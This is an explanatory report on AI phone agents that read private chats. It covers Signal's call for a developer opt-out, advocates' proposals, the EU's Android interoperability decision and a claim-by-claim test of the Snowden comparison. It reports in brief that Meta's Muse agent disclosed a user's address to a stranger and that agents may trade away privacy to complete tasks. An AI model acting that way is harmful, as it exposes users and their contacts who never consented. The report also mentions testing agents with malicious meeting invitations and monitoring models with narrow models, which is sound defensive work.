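Smalley reported in The Record on 23 November that Google and Microsoft had declined to comment and that Apple had not immediately responded. Two days later, TechSpot and InternetUA, both drawing on Politico, wrote that all three companies had declined to comment. Apple may have answered Politico but not The Record, or the reporters may have described the same lack of response differently.

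The news reports included no defence of the built-in assistants from the companies that make them. Reporters could have drawn part of a defence from published documents, such as Google's explanation of when Gemini reads the screen and Apple's promises about its Private Cloud Compute servers.

In its response about Muse, Meta called the agent "private, safe and secure by design" and said it had "engaged constructively" with regulators. TechSpot reported the remarks alongside news of Muse's launch in the United Kingdom. In the quoted remarks, Meta didn't say whether Muse had read anyone's Signal messages or whether it would prevent Muse from doing so.

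Keverenge, Kitson, Reuter, SC Media and Smalley all leave out Whittaker's remark that Signal is "cautiously optimistic" about its talks with Apple and Google. The omission matters most in Smalley's report because she presents the story as a dispute. She reports that Whittaker condemned the companies and that they wouldn't discuss it with a reporter, but not that the two sides were talking.

Reporters had some reason to pass over the talks. Whittaker mentions them only briefly, near the end of a long post. As of early December, neither Apple nor Google seems to have confirmed them publicly, so the only evidence for them is Signal's own account.

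## What advocates ask for and Europe's rules on access

When Signal's screenshot block is on, it stops users' own screenshots as well as an assistant's, because Apple and Google give app makers no easy way to block only the assistant. The two companies control the systems that handle both, so they are better placed to block the assistant alone, and Signal is asking them to do that. In Europe, regulators are making Google open the same parts of the phone to more agents.

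### The campaigners' demands

Whittaker asks Apple, Google and Microsoft for two things. One is a developer opt-out, an easy, well-documented way for an app's maker to bar AI agents from the app's data. It would cover screen reading, files, notifications, programming interfaces (channels that programs use to request data from each other) and any other part of the operating system that serves agents. She also wants apps that opt out to keep working normally, which Signal's current block doesn't achieve.

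She also demands better documentation of how agents access and process data. Without it, a developer who used the opt-out couldn't tell whether it blocked every means of access. She doesn't accept confidential computing as a substitute for the opt-out or the documentation.

Eight of the nine demands in Encrypt It Already, a campaign the EFF began in January 2026, concern encryption itself, such as for Telegram's direct messages and Ring's cameras. In the ninth, the EFF asks Apple and Google to let users block AI access to secure chat apps, one app at a time, and compares this to the permission that controls which apps can access a phone's location. Apple has since added such a setting, but Google hasn't. The EFF also wants remedies for developers, but the control it describes in detail is for users.

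Fight for the Future goes much further. In its letter, it proposes letting developers block agents in a way users can't override, and letting anyone in a private conversation ban agents from it, with the ban on by default. Everyone in a chat would have to consent before an agent could send it to a company's servers. People whose data an agent handles could find out what it had accessed and how long it would keep the data, which Ana currently can't do.

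The letter also demands that data given to an agent "should not be subpoenable". Companies can't promise that, because courts and legislatures decide what can be subpoenaed. The most they can do is avoid holding data they can read.

These proposals differ mainly in who gets to decide.

| Proposal | Who decides | Does it protect Ana if Ben does nothing? | Can Ben override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI permission for each app (EFF) | The phone's owner | Only if access is off by default | Yes |
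| Developer opt-out (Signal) | The app's maker | Yes | Signal hasn't specified |
| Developer block (Fight for the Future) | The app's maker | Yes | No |
| Ban by a participant (Fight for the Future) | Anyone in the chat | Yes, by default | Not if Ana keeps the ban |
| Consent for server processing (Fight for the Future) | Everyone in the chat | Yes, but the phone may still process the chat | No |

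In a March 2026 working paper, Fight for the Future (2026) argues that US law leaves three problems with AI agents largely unsolved: they collect personal data in bulk, they attract hackers because they have access to so much, and they may sacrifice privacy to finish a task as quickly as possible. According to the paper's executive summary, federal and state statutes apply to all three problems but can't keep up with the risks. That would explain why the group addresses its demands to companies, though a company can drop a voluntary standard whenever it becomes inconvenient.

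### How a developer opt-out would work

Whittaker doesn't propose a technical design, but the basic idea is that Signal would declare in its code that agents may not use its data. The operating system would then blank out Signal's window in any screen image it gave an assistant, while a user who took a screenshot would still get a normal picture. The same declaration would keep chats out of the search index and remove message text from notifications before an agent read them.

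The operating system would have to enforce all this. If the declaration were only a request, it would depend on the goodwill of every company that makes an agent.

In the earlier calendar example, Ben's assistant would tell him it can't read Signal, and he would have to type in Ana's friend's address himself. He could still take a screenshot and give it to Gemini. The opt-out would therefore prevent accidental sharing but not deliberate sharing, which no messaging app can stop.

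The opt-out would be harder to apply to agents that use accessibility permissions. Whittaker doesn't name these permissions in her list of routes, although "other OS frameworks" could include them. Google would also have to decide which apps with these permissions are agents, and a company could easily market its agent as a reading aid.

### Objections to the opt-out

One objection to the opt-out is that it would let Signal overrule Ben's choice of software on his own phone. Ana chose to send him the messages, and he may want software to help him translate them or find one among thousands.

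Signal argues that the conversation belongs to Ana too, and that only the app's maker is in a position to protect her by default. Signal already lets users switch off its screenshot block, and the opt-out could work the same way. But switching it off would expose every chat in the app, when Ben may need help with only one message. An override for a single message or conversation would meet most of his needs and expose far less of what other people wrote. Fight for the Future's absolute block would add little protection beyond that, since Ben can copy a message anyway, and would leave him no convenient way to get help.

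Letting any participant ban assistants would give the decision to Ana, which seems fairer than leaving it to Signal. In a large group, though, one cautious member could disable everyone's assistants. Requiring everyone's consent has a similar problem. If ten other members each independently agree with a probability of 0.9, an invented figure, the chance that all of them agree is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. With thirty others, it is about 4%.

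A rule against "AI data access" could block tools that disabled people need as well as Siri AI. A blind user, for example, might rely on a model to describe a photo in a chat. Whittaker says accessibility settings exist to empower people, so she presumably wouldn't want this, but she doesn't explain how to separate such tools from assistants like Siri AI. The rule could exempt tools that process the chat on the phone and keep nothing, because most of Ana's risk comes from storage and transmission. Somebody would have to check that the tools met those conditions. A well-designed opt-out could still be better for disabled people than Signal's present block, which may interfere with magnifiers that contain no AI.

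Large companies could also use an opt-out against competitors. Amazon and Walmart, which SC Media listed among companies barring AI bots, may want to prevent fraud or to keep agents from finding the same product cheaper elsewhere. Meta could bar Gemini and Siri AI from WhatsApp while offering its own AI there.

The usual reply is that an opt-out should apply to all agents equally, so that an app couldn't allow one and block the rest. That would stop Meta from blocking Gemini while letting Muse read WhatsApp's screen. It wouldn't stop Meta from building AI features into WhatsApp, because those don't need the operating system's help. Lawmakers could limit the opt-out to private communications, as the EFF's demand about secure chat apps roughly does, but WhatsApp would still qualify. Signal has no agent of its own to favour, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how other companies would use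 an opt-out.

### The European Commission's decision

The European Union's Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers to let other companies' products work with the same operating system features that their own products use. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the act, specified what this means for AI on Android. The decision is legally binding, but *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (European Commission, 2026) explains that this type of proceeding can't lead to fines.

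The European Commission is concerned that Gemini can read the screen and act in other apps, while agents that users install mostly can't. About 60% of European mobile users have Android devices. The table, based on the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, lists the 11 features that Google must open free of charge.

| Feature | What other companies' agents will be able to do | Can Google require certification? |
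|---|---|---|
| Long press of the home button or navigation handle | Open when the user presses it | No |
| Always-on hotword detection | Open at a spoken phrase, even with the display off | No |
| Centralised access to data stored on the device | Search data that apps and the user have chosen to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Use screen contents, location and other signals to make unprompted suggestions | Yes |
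| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Structured on-device integration | Perform tasks that apps and the user have made available, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate apps in a separate window in the background | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as Bluetooth or brightness | Yes |
| System-level on-device models | Use AI models already installed on the phone | No |
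| On-device model implementation | Run their own models on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keep working when the user isn't looking | No |

The main safeguard is the user's consent. European privacy and cybersecurity law still applies, and Google may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system. For the five features marked "Yes", Google may admit only agents that meet objective privacy, security and integrity standards, as certified by Google or an independent body.

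Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment can take at most four weeks. The features are due in Android 18 by 1 August 2027. Support for detecting several agents' hotwords at once can wait until Android 19, but is due by 1 August 2028.

Google has appealed the EU's orders on AI access and search data to the EU's General Court. It argues that they would undermine privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Under EU law, a decision stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it.

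### Wider exposure or better privacy

In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Google security executives Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) object most strongly to the rule on ambient data, which would let any app ask for live access to the microphone, camera and screen without certification. They also point out that users can bypass certification for the restricted features, and expect scammers to talk people into doing so. Twelve outside experts signed their post. ITIF, a Washington think tank, made a similar objection to the Commission's April draft, warning that sharing data about a user's context poses severe privacy risks.

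Google has an obvious interest in keeping Gemini's advantage, and its executives overstate parts of their case. The European Commission requires the same conditions for users' consent and awareness as apply to Google, yet the executives write of "hidden" access to the microphone and screen. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis of the measures, finds that Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke any certification, and can temporarily suspend an agent on consistent evidence of serious harm to users. The executives, however, say the certifiers could admit agents without any oversight by Google. The analysis also warns that vague conditions, such as being "adequately hardened" against risks, let Google judge its own competitors.

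The objection about consent is much stronger. Bologa (2026) points out in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* that a user may understand why an agent wants to read the screen and still be unable to judge whether it will keep the data safe. Matt Robb, for example, chose "always allow" for Muse and didn't expect it to give a stranger his address.

Bologa also argues for competition, since people may be stuck with an assistant whose data practices they distrust. A rival could process more on the phone, collect less or offer clearer controls, but it can't compete if only Gemini can access the calendar. The decision helps such a rival by letting it run its own models on the device. If Ben replaced Gemini with an agent that kept nothing, Ana's messages wouldn't stay in a Google account for 18 months.

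But Ben, not Ana, chooses the agent. Companies compete for users like Ben, who may prefer an agent that remembers everything his friends tell him. Competition therefore gives companies a good reason to protect users' privacy but a much weaker one to protect the privacy of users' contacts. Bologa proposes testing agents before they get access, for instance with a malicious meeting invitation, and putting Google's own assistant through the same tests. This would help Ana whichever agent Ben chose.

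The new access doesn't exist yet, so neither side can show its effects in practice. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a commentary hostile to the decision, says the most likely outcome is that no major agent will adopt features available only on Android in the EU. In that case, the decision would have little effect on competition or the exposure of users' data.

Apple (2026) blames the absence of Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU on regulators' "refusal to engage constructively" with solutions that preserve privacy and security, and gives no launch date. Europeans' iPhones are therefore less exposed to Siri AI's risks, but their owners cannot choose whether to have it.

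### Whether an equal opt-out fits the decision

An opt-out that blocked every agent, including Gemini, would probably comply with the decision, which requires Google to give other companies the same access its own services have. If Gemini gets a blank window from Signal, a rival that also gets a blank window has equal access. Blocking rivals but not Gemini would defeat the decision's purpose.

The Commission's text already lets apps such as Signal stay out of two of the features. Agents can search stored data only if the app and the user have both chosen to share it, and structured integration covers only tasks that both have made available. For ambient data, context-aware intelligence and screen automation, the Commission mentions the user's consent but not the app's. These are the features that expose the screen, so the text does not resolve Signal's main problem.

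A rival might complain that Google had introduced the opt-out to make the opened features useless, especially if many popular apps adopted it. Google would have trouble defending the opt-out on privacy grounds alone because, according to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission held in an earlier decision about Apple that Article 6(7) allows exceptions to protect a system's integrity, which it distinguished from privacy and security. Google could better defend the opt-out by arguing that the app's maker chose it and that it applied to Gemini too.

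Daring Fireball reads the decision as already preventing an app from sharing its data with Gemini alone. On that reading, an app that opens itself to one system-level agent must open itself to all of them. This would address much of the worry about large apps favouring some agents over others, at least on Android in the EU.

The decision may also help a little with Signal's demand for documentation. Google must give third parties complete documentation of the new access, though it is meant for companies that want to read apps, not for developers that want to prevent this. The Commission lists Gmail, Calendar and Messages among the apps that Google will open to other agents. Under an equal opt-out, Signal could therefore block every agent, but Google could not do the same for Messages.

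## Whether the comparison with the Snowden revelations holds

Tiwari said that phones able to spy on their users make Snowden's revelations look like a joke. The comparison involves several claims about the data and who can get it, and some are much better supported than others.

### What Snowden disclosed

On 5 June 2013, The Guardian published the first article based on Snowden's documents. It revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, had first approved the programme in 2006 and had renewed its order about every ninety days.

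According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, the order covered nearly all the call records of certain phone companies (*Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215*, 2014). The records listed both phone numbers and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years.

Before an analyst could look up a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts, which the NSA called three "hops". If, for illustration, everyone had 100 contacts and none of them overlapped, one starting number would lead to 100 + 100<sup>2</sup> + 100<sup>3</sup> = 1,010,100 others. Real contacts overlap a lot, but a search on a single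 suspect could still bring in a huge number of people who had never heard of him.

Under the second programme, PRISM, the NSA used Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to obtain the content of emails and other communications from American internet companies. It could target only people it reasonably believed to be foreigners abroad, but it also got messages that Americans sent to those targets.

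Snowden's documents also showed the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, tapping the cables that carry internet traffic. In a 2011 opinion that the US government declassified after the leaks, the surveillance court said the NSA was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702. About 9% came from tapping cables and the rest from internet companies. Those figures exclude GCHQ's tapping and whatever the NSA collected abroad under other powers.

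### What courts and Congress changed

The oversight board concluded in January 2014 that Section 215 didn't provide an adequate legal basis for the phone records programme, though two of its five members disagreed. The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and the statute allowed only the FBI to obtain records. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

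A federal appeals court also found the programme unlawful in May 2015, and Congress ended bulk collection under Section 215 a month later with the USA Freedom Act. The phone companies then kept the records, and the NSA had to request particular ones. Congress later ended this narrower programme too, as Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* recounts. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to make phone companies hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended that reasoning to much shorter periods.

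Section 702, the power behind PRISM, lasted longer. It lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year certification that the surveillance court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing for renewal before newly elected members took their seats. Privacy groups want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' data, and Guariglia (2026), writing for the EFF in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, opposed using the defence bill at all.

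Technology companies also responded by encrypting much more of their traffic, and WhatsApp adopted the encryption protocol that Signal uses. This encryption was probably the most useful protection to come out of the leaks, but agents get around it by reading messages on the phone itself.

### The comparison claim by claim

| | Phone records under Section 215 | PRISM and cable tapping | Phone agents in late 2026 |
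|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of data | Metadata about calls | Content and metadata | Messages, photos, emails and whatever is on the screen |
| People covered | Most Americans | Foreign targets and people in contact with them, and many others through cable tapping | Users and the people who write to them |
| Secrecy | Secret until June 2013 | Secret until June 2013 | Advertised, with gaps in the documentation |
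| Consent | None | None | The user's, but not their contacts' |
| Who holds the data | The NSA | The NSA and GCHQ | The user's phone or the agent's maker |
| Purpose | Finding terrorism suspects | Foreign intelligence | Doing tasks for the user and, at some companies, training models |
| How a government gets it | It already has it | It already has it | From the company or from the phone |

Tiwari's argument is strongest on the kind of data involved. Call records might have shown that Ana phoned a women's refuge and then Ben, but an analyst would have had to guess why. An agent that reads their chat gets the reason, along with the friend's new address. The oversight board thought even call records were revealing, because the circumstances of a call can suggest what it was about. But PRISM also collected content, so the difference between agents and the NSA's surveillance in 2013 is not simply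 one of content versus metadata.

He is less convincing on numbers. His "billions of devices" are phones that might one day run an agent, whereas the NSA had the call records of most Americans without their consent. But agents affect many more people than use them. Suppose that 1% of people had an agent that stored their messages with a company, and that everybody wrote to 100 others chosen at random. The chance that at least one of a person's correspondents had such an agent would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Both figures are invented, and people don't choose their correspondents at random. Having a few messages exposed this way is also very different from having five years of call records in a government database.

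The comparison is weakest on secrecy. Snowden's disclosures caused an outcry partly because the government had relied on a reading of Section 215 of the Patriot Act that, in the view of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, nobody would get from the text. Apple, by contrast, announced Onscreen Awareness in a press release. The details of what agents collect, and any government demands for that data, remain hidden.

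Phone customers could not opt out of the Section 215 programme, while Ben can leave his assistant off. Fight for the Future doubts that users understand how much they are agreeing to, because an agent has access to so many other systems. Even if Ben fully understood, Ana would be in much the same position as a phone customer in 2013, because she cannot turn his assistant off.

The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the EU, has started looking at data about people who don't use an agent themselves. According to InternetUA, in October the commission made Elon Musk's company X stop training AI on third parties' data from its Grok chatbot. Commissioner Niamh Sweeney said it is much harder to inform people, or let them object, when they have no idea that anyone is processing their data. While the NSA's programme was secret, no regulator could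 have intervened against it as the commission did with X.

It also matters who holds the data. The oversight board argued that a government poses a unique threat to privacy because it can compel and prosecute people. Congress seems to have agreed, since its 2015 remedy left the records with the phone companies. Data from agents is already on the phone or with companies such as Google, which can't arrest Ben. The board also warned of "mission creep", where an organisation gathers information for one purpose and ends up using it for another. Companies can do that too, and some already train models on conversations that people started to get an errand done.

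### How a government could get the data

Tiwari pointed out that a government that got AI agents' data from technology companies would not need to break encryption or put spyware on a phone. Section 702 already lets US intelligence agencies demand such data when the target is a foreigner abroad. If Ben lives in Lisbon and keeps his Gemini history on, an agency that targeted him could presumably get any part of his chat with Ana that Google had stored. Whether any agency has used the law this way is not public.

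US agencies also buy location data and other data from commercial brokers without a warrant, because they take the position that *Carpenter* applies only when they compel a company to produce records. Just Security cites earlier press reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. It also cites reports that several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes browsing history and the contents of communications. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never took it up.

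These purchases are the best evidence that Tiwari's scenario is realistic, because the apps collected the data for commercial reasons and the government bought it later. They also make phone agents look less exceptional. Before anyone had Siri AI, agencies were already buying Americans' data on a larger scale than Section 215 ever allowed, and they could continue without phone agents.

Nothing suggests that Apple, Google, Meta or OpenAI sells brokers the information its agents read. A small company losing money on its agent would be more likely to do so.

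### The case for the comparison

In 2013, an agency that wanted someone's messages, photos and emails might have needed several programmes to get them, and encryption has since made some of those programmes much less productive. A phone agent can gather all three in readable form. Tiwari called Recall's database a "honeypot", according to Chalmers' *Signal and the fight for private communication*. The term applies even better to a company that keeps such data for millions of users, because one intrusion or one change in the law could expose them all.

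In *AI and Spying*, Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, uses the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance from spying. A detective who puts someone under surveillance reports where they went, whom they met and what they bought, while one who spies on them taps their phone and reports what they said. Schneier argues that computers made surveillance cheap enough to do to everybody, but that spying remained limited because somebody still had to listen to the conversations. AI removes that limit because it can summarise millions of conversations, sort them by topic and search past ones, for instance to find everyone who talked about attending a particular protest.

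In his terms, the Section 215 programme was mass surveillance, while PRISM was spying on chosen targets, even if there were many of them. Mass spying would be new, and phone agents handle the material it would need.

An older case shows how much labour surveillance used to take. During the Vietnam War, the US Army monitored civil rights groups and anti-war demonstrators with some 1,500 agents, who kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about one agent for every 67 people on file. With a language model, an analyst could search a dataset for people who hold a particular opinion. Just Security raises this concern partly because the Pentagon announced deals in May 2026 to run eight companies' AI on its classified networks. Two of those companies, Google and OpenAI, also make phone agents. However, supplying a model to the Pentagon is very different from giving it users' data, and there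 is no sign that either company has given it such data.

The models would also make mistakes. Just Security cites a study that found five models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20% to 60%. A false accusation from a model could put someone on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge.

### The case against it

Nobody has publicly disclosed a government programme that collects data in bulk through phone agents. Tiwari describes what governments could ask for, but his reported remarks don't include an example of a government asking for it.

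The most relevant recent evidence is Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published on 3 November 2026. It reports that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to collect and interpret vast amounts of public and private data, almost entirely in secret, and that the tools can probably map relationships and track people's movements. Privacy International pieced this together from leaked documents, procurement requests and public statements. The report makes Schneier's prediction about analysis more believable, but its key findings don't mention phone agents as a source of the data.

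Prosecutors want Signal messages. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal chats cited in Minneapolis protest indictment* reports that a US indictment of 15 people associated with Direct Action Minnesota, a coalition of protest groups, includes more than 100 messages and cites over a dozen Signal group chats. The indictment alone is not evidence that an AI agent was involved, because a group member or anyone with access to an unlocked phone could have handed over the messages.

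The lack of a known programme is only moderately reassuring, because the US government hadn't acknowledged the Section 215 programme before June 2013 either. But agents would probably be a worse source for bulk collection than phone companies were. A few phone companies sent the NSA new call records every day in a standard form. Agent data is spread across people's phones and several companies' servers, some of it disappears within days, and Apple says it can't read what passes through Private Cloud Compute. An agency's collection would have gaps, and it would miss everyone who had switched the features off and whose friends had too.

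Tiwari's comparison is a fair warning about what agents would make possible if companies stored more data and governments asked for it, but it describes late 2026 poorly. Even as a warning, "a joke" goes too far, because the NSA collected most Americans' call records for years, while privacy damage from agents on that scale is still hypothetical.

### Whether reading by a machine counts as collection

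In March 2013, a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. After Snowden's disclosures showed otherwise, he defended his answer by citing a 1982 Defense Department manual. The manual counted electronic data as "collected" once somebody had processed it into intelligible form. The personal blog emptysqua.re says the manual counted data as collected only when a human analyst read it, but that summary is more favourable to Clapper than the actual wording. The department replaced the definition in 2016, and information now generally counts as collected when one of its intelligence agencies receives it.

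If only human reading counts as collection, Google could store 18 months of Ben's chats without collecting anything until a reviewer opened one. If receipt counts, Google collects Ana's message as soon as Ben's phone sends it, but an assistant that works entirely on the phone collects nothing, because nobody else receives the message. The definition based on receipt is much closer to what most people would mean by "collect". It also matches the risk better, since a company can't hand over a message it never received.

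The blog's author borrows a comparison from the philosophers Eldon Soifer and David Elliott, in which someone being watched in the shower cares a lot whether the observer is the neighbour or the neighbour's cat. He thinks an advertising network is more or less like the cat, but a language model is different because it can infer secrets from what people have openly disclosed. Even if a model read his data without passing it on, he worries that a government analyst might open the file years later, and that he might feel embarrassed that the model had the information.

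The stored file is the more serious problem. People will differ about whether a machine can embarrass them, but the file can hurt even someone who never thought about the machine. Agents can also act on what they read, a danger that Clapper's critics had less reason to consider. Muse gave Matt Robb's address to a stranger without anyone at Meta having to read it.

### Marlinspike on the monitoring of users

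Marlinspike thinks AI companies are already building something bigger than what Snowden exposed. He said this to the economist Tyler Cowen in *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded on 10 October 2026 and released on 25 November. Constantin reports that Marlinspike described companies scoring everything users do for "badness" and sending the worst of it to human reviewers. He called this a machinery of mass surveillance "larger and more efficient" than any other in history.

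He criticises the companies' effort to catch misuse, such as people asking a chatbot for help with a crime. In one respect this effort is more intrusive than the Section 215 programme. An NSA official had to find reasonable suspicion about a phone number before anyone searched the records, whereas a misuse filter scans what everyone writes to find out whom to suspect. But the companies have a much better reason to look at their own services than the NSA had to hold the whole country's call records, and they can't prosecute anyone.

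Companies can, however, report people to the police, and they face growing pressure to do so. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in an attack on a high school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later admitted that the attacker had discussed it with ChatGPT and that the company had chosen not to alert the authorities. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026) describes many Canadians asking why it had not. If companies start reporting such conversations routinely, their monitoring will look much more like a government programme.

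Marlinspike would rather have the companies monitor their models than their users. They would train narrow models that each recognise one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to check their general models. This might catch an agent that leaks private messages, and it would let a company offer a chatbot without being able to read users' conversations, as Marlinspike's own chatbot business does. It wouldn't identify a user who is planning a shooting unless the model's answers revealed the plan. He would presumably accept that limitation, but many people would not after Tumbler Ridge.

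His argument applies to phone agents whenever one sends a chat to a company that screens for misuse. Ana might make a tasteless joke to Ben on Signal, where nobody else can read it. If Ben's agent uploads the conversation to answer a question about dinner, the company's filter could flag her joke and pass it to a reviewer, even though she has never used the company's service.
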